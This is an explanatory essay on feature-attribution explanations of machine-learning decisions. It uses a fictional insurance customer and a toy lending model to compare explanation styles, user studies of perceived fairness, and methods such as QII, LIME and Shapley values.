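# Input-influence explanations of machine learning models, and whether they show what an algorithm believes

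## What an input-influence explanation says and what people infer from it

An input-influence explanation lists the inputs to a computer model's decision, with a measure of how strongly each one raised or lowered the result. Computer scientists developed methods for calculating such lists because many of the models that help to price insurance, grant loans or rank job applicants are too complicated for anyone to follow. The law has added to the demand, since European data-protection rules give people a limited right to "meaningful information about the logic" behind significant automated decisions, and lenders in the United States must state their reasons when they refuse credit. A list of influences looks like an obvious way to meet both requirements, though philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it counts as either the logic of a decision or a reason for it.

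For *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues wrote mock notices with those legal duties in mind and showed them to volunteers. One notice concerns car insurance. Each driver's premium depends on a model's prediction of their chance of having an accident and making a claim. Sarah, a fictional customer, has missed the cheapest tier. The notice lists five factors and marks each with plus or minus signs.

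| Factor in the notice | Mark | Sarah's details |
|---|---|---|
| Age | − − − | 35 |
| Driving experience | − − − | 17 years |
| Adherence to speed limit | − | Breaks the limit about once every two months |
| Trips at night | + + | 20% of her driving |
| Miles per month | + | 800 |

The signs refer to the predicted chance of an accident, so a minus is in Sarah's favour and a plus is against her. That is quick to read, but other things are harder to understand. Sarah has had one accident, which was not her fault. It is in her file but not in the notice. The notice also has seven minuses and only three pluses, which seems odd for a customer who has just missed the best price.

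### The parts of the explanation

A model here is a mathematical function that turns a set of inputs (Sarah's age, her mileage and so on) into an output, in this case a predicted chance of an accident. Developers build the function from past cases with known inputs and outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit those cases. The insurer in the example had data on thousands of other drivers. To reach a decision, the insurer also needs a rule for turning the predicted chance into a premium.

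A feature is one input variable. A feature attribution is the number that a method calculates for it, or the method itself. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as *f*, the case as *x* and the output as *f(x)*. Additive methods split a total among the features, and all of them measure influence against a baseline, which is a reference input, *x′*, or a set of reference inputs. For most of them, the total is the difference *f(x) − f(x′)*. In a hypothetical example, the model predicts an accident risk of 10% for the baseline driver and 7% for Sarah, so the method splits minus three percentage points among her features.

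The seven minuses make sense given a baseline, because Sarah may well be safer than the reference driver but still not safe enough for the cheapest tier. She cannot check this, since the notice gives neither the reference nor the cut-off. The signs also depend on the baseline. Being 35 probably lowers the predicted risk compared with being 19, but might raise it compared with being 50. Developers commonly use an input of all zeros, the population average or a sample of training cases as the baseline, and each choice can produce different numbers for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

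Sarah's notice is meant to be both post hoc and local. A post hoc explanation is made after training, usually with a simpler model or a separate calculation, and leaves the original model unchanged. A local explanation covers one decision rather than the model's overall behaviour, and may not hold even for very similar inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image where a change would most affect the output. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A driver who is a year older than Sarah, or who drives 50 miles more, might also get a different set of marks.

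Such shifts can occur when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Night driving might raise the predicted risk a lot for a 19-year-old and hardly at all for a 50-year-old, and a single mark beside "trips at night" cannot show that difference.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model actually produces its output. Sarah's notice can't be judged for faithfulness, because Binns and colleagues were studying how fair the decisions seemed to people and made the notices up without a working model. Faithfulness matters a great deal for a real notice. Lipton warned that developers trying to satisfy users might, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compared this danger with university admissions, where talk of an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial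 or gender discrimination.

### Why a formula open to inspection can still be impossible to follow

Sarah might reasonably ask for the model itself instead of a list. Companies often keep their models secret. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) distinguishes this secrecy from a more extreme opacity, in which even the designers cannot understand how the system operates. Publishing the parameters would end the secrecy but would not solve this second problem.

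Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A scoring formula with five factors easily meets this standard, because a person only has to multiply each factor by its weight and add up the results. Such a formula is a linear model, in which each extra unit of an input adds the same amount to the output whatever the other inputs are. A linear model with ten thousand factors does not meet the standard. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, lists of rules or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human concentration keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude.

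John Zerilli, whose defence of belief-like explanations is central to the dispute, uses this test to distinguish three grades of openness in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). A model is *fathomable* if a person can take in the whole of it at once, as with a simple linear formula. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect its parts but lacks the attention and memory to hold them all in mind, as with long lists of rules and large linear models. It is merely *tractable* if it consists of exact, computable operations but nobody can explain what its parts are doing. Every technical system is at least tractable, which Zerilli calls being a "mathematical glass box", and deep neural networks are only tractable.

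One of his examples is a network that scores the risk that prisoners will reoffend, with 80 input variables and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 artificial neurons. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and there is one output, the network has roughly 1,400 parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A clerk with a calculator could work through one prisoner's case in a day. The clerk would get the right score but have very little idea why the prisoner received it, because the inputs interact at every layer and no step of the calculation can be attributed to a single input. From here on, "opaque model" means a model whose route from inputs to output no person can follow, even with full access to the parameters.

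The boundaries between the grades are rougher than the definitions suggest. Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity but classes random forests as intelligible, even though they combine the results of many decision trees and are not linear. People can also misread parameters that are readable. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so someone who looked only at the weight on vaccination could draw exactly the wrong lesson from a transparent formula. Zerilli puts human beings in the same grade as neural networks, and much of his case depends on that comparison.

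### Four claims about one list

Sarah, or an official who reviews her complaint, could take the two pluses beside night driving in at least four ways:

- Night driving raised her predicted chance of an accident.
- The algorithm believes that night driving indicates accidents.
- The algorithm will treat similar drivers alike, and raise the predicted risk of others who drive at night as she does.
- Night driving is the reason she did not get the cheapest premium.

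Only the claim about influence restates the notice. The others need further evidence, but in practice people infer them, and several more, without noticing that they have gone beyond what the list states.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about Alex, an applicant for a higher credit-card limit whom a small neural network had given a score of 31. From a chart of influences, all nine could correctly say which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four of them also took the sign and size of an influence to show what would happen to the score if that feature increased, and three read the chart as advice on what Alex should change. One participant reasoned that the features with negative contributions must have had low values, "and we need to increase them". The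 chart does not support this, because a value can also count against an applicant by being too high. In Sarah's case, the same reasoning would lead her to conclude from the three minuses beside her age that her premium will fall as she gets older.

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 people, 54 of whom saw a chart of influences with only a brief note on what it communicated. These 54 answered 67.6% of the questions correctly when the chart contained the answer, and 49.3% across all ten questions. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the two published figures imply that people chose it only about 37% of the time. Some of this may be reluctance to choose an option that looks like giving up, and nobody in the study had a real application at stake. Still, about a third of the answers were wrong even when the chart contained the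 answer.

Saying that an algorithm believes something need not imply that it has a mind. For Zerilli, a model's belief is whatever helps to predict its behaviour in the way that a belief helps to predict a person's. He takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A desire is a goal, and a model like the insurer's has hardly any goal beyond producing the score. Supporting a claim of belief therefore requires showing that ascribing the belief helps people to predict outputs beyond the one explained. Some of the volunteers whom Binns and colleagues interviewed ascribed beliefs without such evidence. One supposed that the computer had "used the same sort of reasoning that I did", and another read a remark about speeding as a commandment, "thou shalt obey all the laws".

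Finding out whether the algorithm will treat similar cases alike requires testing it on other inputs. Two drivers can match on every factor in the notice and still differ in something that interacts with night driving. People still readily assume consistency. Xuan and colleagues showed their nine interviewees a different kind of chart, which traced how Alex's score would change as one feature varied, and all nine expected the same trends to hold for other applicants.

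A reason here is a consideration in light of which an agent acted, and Taylor defines a reason explanation as one that gives information about the agent's own motivations. She contrasts this with identifying a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. An influence may not even be a difference maker. The notice does not show whether Sarah would have reached the cheapest tier by driving only in daylight. Taylor gives the example of a mortgage refusal in which the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. Loan history might count because it indicates responsible use of credit, or merely because it goes with being well off, and the applicant has more to complain about if wealth is what counts. Calling an influence a reason therefore requires establishing who or what acted on that consideration, and why it counted.

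Zerilli and his critics disagree about how much of this a person needs. Zerilli holds that a brief explanation in the form of beliefs is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided that it lets people predict the model well enough, even if nobody can interpret the model itself. The judge must already know what a good decision in the field looks like, and the explanation must be offered only as a justification. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that post hoc explanations do not match the original model perfectly, and she wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. Taylor doubts that automated systems have reasons to give at all, and would rather judge them by their outcomes. Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions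 that developers rarely state. On that view, even the modest claim that night driving raised Sarah's predicted risk is incomplete until the insurer adds what it compared her with.

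## Choosing among four types of explanation

The insurer could have sent Sarah other kinds of explanation besides a list of influences. Before writing their mock notices, Binns and colleagues looked for explanations that a company could plausibly use to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law behind the phrase "meaningful information about the logic". They read technical papers on interpretable models and legal discussions of what the regulation demands. They kept only model-agnostic methods, which work for any kind of model, such as LIME and Quantitative Input Influence (two ways of calculating a list of influences). They then condensed the remaining proposals into four styles, based on the kind of information a customer would see.

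The styles are defined by the content of the explanation, so methods that calculate influence in very different ways, and produce different numbers for the same decision, can count as the same style. After choosing a style, a company still has to choose among these methods.

Earlier researchers had presented these explanations in sentences, graphs and bullet points. Binns and colleagues wrote all four as plain text, so that layout would not affect the results. In informal tests, people mostly didn't pay attention to the explanations as separate from the story around them, and no one focused on the explanations until the researchers put them in a dialog box.

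### Sarah's premium explained four ways

| Style | What it presents | Sarah's version |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Each input, with a measure of how far it pushed the decision up or down | Plus and minus signs beside five factors |
| Sensitivity | The change in an input that would have altered the outcome | She would have reached the cheapest tier with 10% or less of her driving at night, or with 700 miles or less a month |
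| Case-based | The most similar case in the model's training data | Claire, 38, had 18 years' experience, drove 850 miles a month, 25% of her trips at night, sometimes broke the speed limit, and had an accident within a year |
| Demographic | Outcomes for people in the same categories | The cheapest tier went to 29% of female drivers, 31% of drivers in their thirties, 26% of regular night drivers, and so on |

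Influence and sensitivity are easy to confuse because both single out particular factors and seem to rank them. Influence is how much a factor counted towards the score, compared with a baseline, and does not depend on the cut-off for the cheapest tier. Sensitivity is how far the factor would have to move to change the decision, so calculating it requires that cut-off but no baseline.

A made-up linear model shows the difference. Suppose it gives Sarah a 7% chance of an accident, and the cheapest tier is for drivers at 6% or below. Every 100 miles driven per month adds one percentage point to the risk, as does every 10% of driving done at night. The baseline driver covers 700 miles a month and never drives at night. Sarah drives 800 miles a month, 20% of them at night, so her mileage adds one point and her night driving adds two, which fits the one plus and two pluses in her notice. To reach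 the cheapest tier, she could drive 100 fewer miles a month or cut her night driving to 10%. Night driving has twice the influence of mileage, but she would have to halve it, whereas cutting her mileage by an eighth would be enough.

For a feature with weight *wᵢ* in a linear model, the influence is *wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)* and the change needed is *(t − f(x))/wᵢ*, where *t* is the cut-off. If the insurer switches to a baseline driver who covers 800 miles, Sarah's mileage has no influence, but driving 700 miles would still get her the better price. If it lowers the cut-off to 5% instead, every influence stays the same and the required changes double. So someone who assumes that changing a factor with a small influence would gain them little may be badly wrong.

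The sensitivity notice also leaves out Sarah's age, experience and speeding, perhaps because no realistic change in them would have been enough, or perhaps because she can't change her age. It treats each change separately, although in the linear example 750 miles a month with 15% at night would also work, and a driver who gives up night trips will probably drive fewer miles anyway. Sarah also doesn't learn why 700 miles is acceptable and 701 is not. Computer scientists now usually call such explanations counterfactual, because they describe what would have happened if the inputs had been different.

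Sarah can learn from the case-based notice what happened to Claire, a driver like her. Claire's story is easy to understand but hard to evaluate, because the notice includes no measure of similarity, and many of the thousands of other drivers in the data may have resembled Sarah and never made a claim. Claire's case, though the most similar, may also have had no special effect on Sarah's score, since a neural network keeps only its parameters after training and does not look up past customers when it scores a new one.

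The demographic notice suits a customer who wants to know how people like her usually fare. It is the only one of the four explanations to mention Sarah's earlier accident. Of drivers with one accident that was not their fault, 15% reached the cheapest tier, the lowest of the six figures in the notice. The notice also gives a figure for women, but Sarah cannot tell whether the model uses sex as an input or the insurer counted the results by sex afterwards. Because she belongs to all six groups, she cannot work out her own chance of qualifying from the six percentages. They also don't show her how the model reached its score.

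### What the interviewees made of them

In the first of their three studies, Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city, who each read 15 cases and thought aloud about them. The cases concerned car insurance, loans, promotions at work, overbooked flights and bank accounts that a computer had frozen on suspicion of money laundering. The researchers made every case end badly for the person concerned, because people are most likely to want an explanation when that happens.

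One interviewee, reading about a loan applicant with "a minus 7 for existing debts", agreed that debt was relevant but thought the number was out of proportion. The list of influences gives no way to settle this objection because it doesn't include the scale, and minus 7 would be a heavy penalty on a scale of ten but a trivial one on a scale of a thousand. Another interviewee found every factor understandable and relevant, but couldn't see how each one fitted into "the big picture".

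Arithmetic can resolve part of that complaint. If a bank publishes its baseline and all the numbers, the applicant can add them up and check that they account for the difference in score. But the sum does not show how the factors worked together inside the model, or why debt should count for seven rather than three. In a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one participant had much the same difficulty and wanted more on "how the weights were generated", though eight participants found feature-based explanations helpful and clear.

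The sensitivity style did better with people who wanted something to act on. One interviewee thought it right to refuse a man a loan while telling him that another £2,000 of income, or a smaller request, would have been enough. The same precision put another interviewee off because she could not see why the cut-off was where it was. She concluded that the computer must be using arbitrary thresholds and called it "mean". An interviewee said "That gives you nothing" about a demographic notice on frozen accounts.

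Interviewees also had a more basic objection to case-based and demographic notices. One employee's poor performance, they said, does not mean that a similar employee will perform poorly, and group statistics do not justify a decision about an individual. But a model trained on past cases generalises from other people whichever notice the company sends. Claire's story makes this obvious, whereas a list of plus and minus signs beside Sarah's own details looks much more like an assessment of Sarah. Some of the hostility to the case-based style may therefore be directed at statistical prediction, which the other styles make harder to notice.

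### Ratings with and without a comparison

Two online experiments measured the differences between styles. In one, the researchers divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw a single style of explanation throughout, and a control group saw none. For each of 12 cases, participants used a five-point scale to respond to statements that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair and that the person deserved the outcome. The researchers left out the overbooked flights because nearly all the interviewees had found those decisions very unfair.

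In the other experiment, 65 people each saw all four styles of explanation, so they could compare them directly. They read about applicants whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, with each company using a different style. The table lists the statistically significant tests. *F* compares the variation between the average ratings for each style with the variation among ratings of the same style, and *p* is the probability of an *F* at least that large if style made no difference.

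| Judgement | One style per person | All four styles, loans | All four styles, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair process | *F* = 2.71, *p* = 0.046 (loans only) | *F* = 7.52, *p* < 0.001 | *F* = 4.5, *p* = 0.004 |
| Appropriate factors | *F* = 5.35, *p* = 0.001 | *F* = 3.31, *p* = 0.02 | *F* = 6.44, *p* = 0.0003 |
| Deserved outcome | None | *F* = 7.31, *p* = 0.0001 | None |

Binns and colleagues concluded that explanation style matters mainly when people can compare several styles. The one-style experiment only partly supports this. Its result for fair process is weak, since it barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05 and the researchers ran several such tests, but its result for appropriate factors is about as strong as those from the other experiment. The *F* values imply that style accounted for only about 4% to 8% of the variation in ratings even when people saw all four styles. These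 tests also seem to compare the four styles only with one another, so they do not show whether any explanation was better than none.

The case-based style did worst. When people could compare styles, they consistently rated it below the sensitivity style on appropriateness and fairness of process, and in the loan cases also on whether the applicant deserved the outcome. They sometimes rated it below the other styles too.

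The researchers suggested that people who repeatedly see the same kind of notice get used to it and concentrate on the facts of the case. People may also have firm views on whether an insurer should consider age at all, and every version of a case listed the same inputs. Which experiment is more realistic depends on the customer. Most people who complain about a premium will have one letter from one insurer, but someone comparing mortgages might have several.

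Binns and colleagues also measured how strongly the judgements were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. People who considered the process fair tended to think the outcome was deserved (0.69), and approval of the factors was correlated with both fairness (0.60) and desert (0.51). The correlation between fairness and desert was higher than the 0.48 found in an analysis of 45 earlier studies, mostly about human decisions in organisations. Understanding was more weakly correlated with fairness (0.40), approval of the factors (0.40) and desert (0.36).

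The researchers had not expected understanding to correlate with approval of the factors or the outcome, because a person can understand a decision and still object to it. A clear explanation may reassure people, or people who already approve of a decision may be more willing to say they understand it. The correlations fit both accounts, and no one checked whether the people who said they understood actually did.

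They could not have checked, because no working model produced the notices. Binns and colleagues were aware that choosing an explanation style by its ratings is risky, because a style could make decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases. Such a style would be open to the same complaint as other attempts to steer people without their noticing. The scenarios were also hypothetical, nobody could appeal, and the notices differed in length as well as content.

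### Whether the findings held

An explanation of an unfair decision ought to make people rate it as less fair. We can't tell from Binns and colleagues' ratings which styles do this, because Sarah's insurer was imaginary, so it is neither true nor false that it treated her worse than other customers. Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied this question with the same four styles. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, reports that they found sensitivity and case-based explanations better at exposing differences in how fairly the model treated different cases. Input influence and demographic explanations made people more confident that they understood the model, and so led them to rate it as fairer.

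The low fairness ratings of case-based explanations count in their favour if the decisions being explained were unfair. A company that wanted to hide unfair decisions would have reason to prefer input-influence explanations.

*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024), a much larger study, did not reproduce the case-based penalty. It analysed answers from 3,068 people in the United States. Each person read about one job candidate, one recommendation on whether to hire, and either one explanation or none. The experimenters varied whether the candidate was above or below average, whether the recommendation was favourable, neutral or unfavourable, and whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. They modelled the explanations on the 2018 wording and added a fifth style, a statement that auditors had checked the system.

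For recommendations from the AI system, demographic explanations had the lowest fairness ratings of the four styles. Ratings were higher for sensitivity explanations by 0.620, for case-based explanations by 0.615 and for input-influence explanations by 0.270. These figures are regression coefficients, which can be compared with one another but are not points on the rating scale. Sensitivity explanations were also rated fairer than no explanation, by 0.456, while input-influence explanations had no significant advantage over no explanation. People also said they understood the AI system's recommendation better with sensitivity explanations than with input-influence ones. When the recommendation came from a human expert, the style of explanation made almost no difference to fairness ratings.

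So style can matter to people who see only one style. That conflicts with Binns and colleagues' main conclusion, but perhaps not with their account of it. Participants in their one-style experiment read a dozen cases with the same kind of notice and had time to get used to it, whereas participants in the later experiment read only one case. The later experiment could also detect smaller differences, because it had around 250 people per style for the AI decisions, compared with 65 in the earlier one.

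Another possible reason is that every decision in the 2018 studies was a refusal. In the hiring experiment, a favourable recommendation raised the perceived fairness of the AI system by 0.369 over an unfavourable one, so the outcome mattered more than the choice between input influence and demographic explanations. The same paper describes an earlier study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022), in which explanations had a significant effect on perceived fairness when the outcome was good but a negligible one when it was bad. If this is generally true, explanations have the least effect on perceived fairness among people who receive bad outcomes, who are also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

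Newer evidence on rejected job applicants is more encouraging. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) used scenarios with 921 people to compare rejection letters with and without an explanation. The explanation made both the outcome and the process seem fairer, whether an AI system or a human recruiter had made the decision. It also made people more willing to recommend the employer. But the study tested only one kind of explanation, a comparison with other candidates on objective criteria, which doesn't quite match any of the four styles. The result supports giving rejected applicants an explanation, but it doesn't show which of the four styles to choose.

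Differences between readers can be larger than differences between explanation styles. In the hiring experiment, people with excellent computer skills rated the fairness of the AI system's decisions 0.800 higher than people with average skills did, and people with a master's degree rated it 0.721 higher than people with a high-school education did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites other work in which experience with AI and demographic background affected judgements of fairness. A notice that satisfies a company's own staff may therefore not satisfy its customers.

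Most recent studies compare counterfactual explanations, which descend from the sensitivity style, with an alternative. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) studied smart environments, in which fixed rules control the devices. Its 17 participants liked the simple language of ordinary causal explanations and preferred them when time was short, but preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. The study was small and its systems were much simpler than the insurer's model, but its findings fit the reactions of the 2018 interviewees, who valued the sensitivity notices for the alternatives they offered.

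*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent comparison with input influence. Participants worked under four conditions: no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one specific alternative, such as driving exactly 700 miles a month, and an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as the "700 or less" in Sarah's sensitivity notice. Intervals led to the best understanding of the model and the most demonstrated trust in it. Greater trust is only an improvement if the model deserves it, so the result for understanding is more useful. Each participant tried all four conditions, as in the 2018 experiment with the stronger effects of style, so intervals might have less of an advantage for a customer who receives a single notice.

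## Calculating the influence of each input

A company that decides to send its customers a list of influences still has to calculate the numbers, and the available methods disagree even about very simple models. This made-up lending model is small enough to work through by hand:

*risk* = 0.1 + 0.2*I* + 0.4*ID*

*I* is 1 for an applicant with a low income and 0 for anyone else, and *D* is 1 for an applicant with existing debt. The lender also records *H*, which is 1 for an applicant with no loan history, but the model doesn't use it. The last term is an interaction, because debt raises the predicted risk of default only when income is low.

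| | No existing debt | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low income | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The applicant has a low income, existing debt and no loan history, so her risk is 0.7. The baseline is someone with none of these problems, whose risk is 0.1. That leaves a difference of 0.6 to explain.

### Changing one input at a time

The most direct approach is to reset one input to its baseline value, leave the others alone and see how far the score falls. With a higher income, the applicant's risk would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, so low income has an influence of 0.6. Without the debt, it would fall to 0.3, so debt has an influence of 0.4. Giving her a loan history would not change the risk, so her lack of one has an influence of 0.

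Each figure correctly gives the effect of a single change, but they add up to 1.0, which is more than the whole difference. The method counts the interaction twice, because its 0.4 disappears whichever input changes. If each problem is instead added separately to the baseline applicant, low income adds 0.2 and debt adds nothing, so the interaction isn't counted at all.

Gradients apply the same idea to inputs that vary continuously. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes by a tiny amount. If *I* and *D* could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient would be 0.2 + 0.4*D* for income and 0.4*I* for debt. For this applicant, these are again 0.6 and 0.4. The two methods agree only because the risk is linear in each input when the other is held fixed.

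Gradient-based methods can badly misstate an input's influence when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network with one input, whose output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. Raising the input from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input must be responsible for the change. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the method gives the input no credit. Similarly, if an insurer's model had already reached its highest risk score for a driver, the method could give no credit to any of the driver's worst habits.

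### Replacing an input with a random one

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, compared a person with the population instead of with one baseline applicant. Their method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), replaces an input with a value drawn at random from the population and measures the average effect:

*influence of i* = *Q(X)* − *Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)*

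*X* stands for the real inputs, and *X₋ᵢUᵢ* for the same inputs with a random value in place of input *i*. *Q* is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as one person's score, the approval rate for women, or the gap in approval rates between two groups.

Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes and half have debts, independently of each other. Replacing our applicant's income at random leaves her risk at 0.7 half the time and cuts it to 0.1 the other half, for an average of 0.4. So her low income has an influence of 0.3. Replacing her debt at random gives an average of 0.5, so her debt has an influence of 0.2. These are half the one-at-a-time figures, because half of the random draws return the value she already had.

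A random draw doesn't depend on the person's other inputs, so it breaks any correlation with them, as Datta and colleagues intended. They imagined a moving company whose hiring model approves 20% of female applicants. Men can lift heavier weights on average, so approval is correlated with both gender and strength. Giving every woman a random gender doesn't change the number approved, but giving every woman a random lifting ability increases it by 20%. An analyst can conclude that the model uses strength and not gender. This matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

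Replacing single inputs can also miss influence altogether. If a model approves only people who are both old and well paid, a young person on a low income is still refused if only one of these inputs changes, so each has a measured influence of zero. This is common in real data. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and for over half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any measured influence on the result.

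They solved this by replacing inputs in groups and measuring how much each input adds to a group's influence. Replacing both income and debt brings our applicant's average risk down to 0.3, so the pair has a joint influence of 0.4. If the analyst replaces income first, income contributes 0.3 and debt contributes 0.1. If the analyst replaces debt first, each contributes 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt. These add up to 0.4, which is how far the applicant's risk is above the population average.

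QII can also use a fixed comparison. To explain why one person was refused and another accepted, an analyst can use the accepted person's inputs as the replacements.

### Fitting a simple model to nearby cases

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the whole model with a simple one that is approximately right near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case as a set of components that can be switched on or off, such as the words in an email or patches of an image. The algorithm switches off random selections of components, runs the original model on each altered case, and gives more weight to the altered cases that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a limited number of factors, to the results. The formula for the best explanation is:

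*ξ(x)* = argmin over *g* of *L(f, g, πₓ)* + *Ω(g)*

Here *f* is the original model and *g* is a candidate replacement. *L* adds up the squared differences between their outputs, each multiplied by the closeness weight *πₓ*. *Ω* is a penalty for the complexity of *g*. The closeness weight is exp(−distance²/*σ²*), so a smaller width *σ* restricts the fit to a narrower neighbourhood.

In the lending example, switching an input off means resetting it to the baseline. With straight-line distance, the squared distance is the number of inputs changed, so each change multiplies an example's weight by the same fraction *w* = exp(−1/*σ²*). If every on-off pattern appears equally often in the sample, the weight on debt in the fitted model is 0.4/(1 + *w*), and the weight on low income is 0.2 larger.

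| Weight kept per changed input, *w* | Low income | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all patterns count equally) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| Close to 0 (narrowest neighbourhood) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

So the influence of debt doubles as the neighbourhood narrows, and nothing in the lending model determines how wide the neighbourhood should be. The figures also depend on how the patterns are sampled. The algorithm in the original paper first picks how many components to keep and then which ones, so patterns don't appear equally often, and using it would change the figures slightly.

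The fitted model can also be wrong about the case it explains. With *w* = 1, it predicts a risk of 0.6 for the applicant, whose actual score is 0.7. In the narrowest neighbourhood it gets her score right but gives the baseline applicant a risk of −0.3, which is impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled cases and showing it to the user.

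LIME became popular partly because it needs no access to the inside of the model and can expose obvious mistakes. One test used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave heavy weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The example of an image classifier that treats snow as a sign of a wolf also comes from the LIME paper.

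### Sharing out the credit by Shapley values

The averaging that Datta and colleagues used comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. He averaged each member's contribution over all possible orders of joining. In attribution, the inputs are the members and the change in the score is the earnings. The table shows the calculation for our applicant, with the original baseline.

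| Order of adding inputs | Low income adds | Existing debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The missing loan history adds nothing wherever it comes in the order. For *n* inputs, the general formula is:

*φᵢ* = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v(S ∪ {i})* − *v(S)*]

The value function *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

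Shapley showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The axioms are enough to solve the lending example without listing any orders. Additivity lets us treat the 0.2*I* and 0.4*ID* terms separately. Debt is a dummy in the 0.2*I* term, so low income gets all 0.2. The two inputs are symmetric in the 0.4*ID* term, so each gets half of the 0.4.

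This is only as convincing as the axioms. Datta and colleagues thought additivity made "little intuitive sense" for influence, but they accepted another set of conditions that leads to the same rule. That set keeps efficiency and symmetry, and adds a requirement that an input's share not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises. Dividing an interaction equally is also a convention. Debt has no effect without low income, whereas low income adds 0.2 without debt, so someone could reasonably argue that debt is the aggravating factor and should take the whole 0.4.

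SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, made this approach much more widely known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, *g(z′)* = *φ₀* + Σ*φᵢz′ᵢ*, in which each *z′ᵢ* is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is missing. They then proved that only Shapley values give a formula of this kind with three properties:

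- Local accuracy: the formula reproduces the model's output for the case explained.
- Missingness: a missing input gets no attribution.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not go down.

LIME's usual settings can break local accuracy or consistency. The fitted score of 0.6 for our applicant breaks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee worked out which settings avoid these failures. Their weights force the fitted line to match the model exactly when all the inputs are present and when none are. Among the other patterns, those with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs present get the most weight. With 15 inputs, a pattern with one missing gets about 1,700 times the weight of a pattern with seven missing. LIME's usual weights instead fall with distance from the case being explained.

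Some natural shortcuts violate consistency. One method for decision trees, called Saabas values, follows a case down the tree and credits each input with the change in the average prediction when the tree checks it. Suppose again that half of all applicants have low incomes and half have debts. A tree that checks income first takes our applicant from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.7, so income and debt get 0.2 each. A tree that checks debt first takes her from 0.3 to 0.4 and then to 0.7, so debt gets 0.1 and income gets 0.3. The two trees make identical predictions for everyone. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that Saabas values are inconsistent because they don't average over all orders of the inputs.

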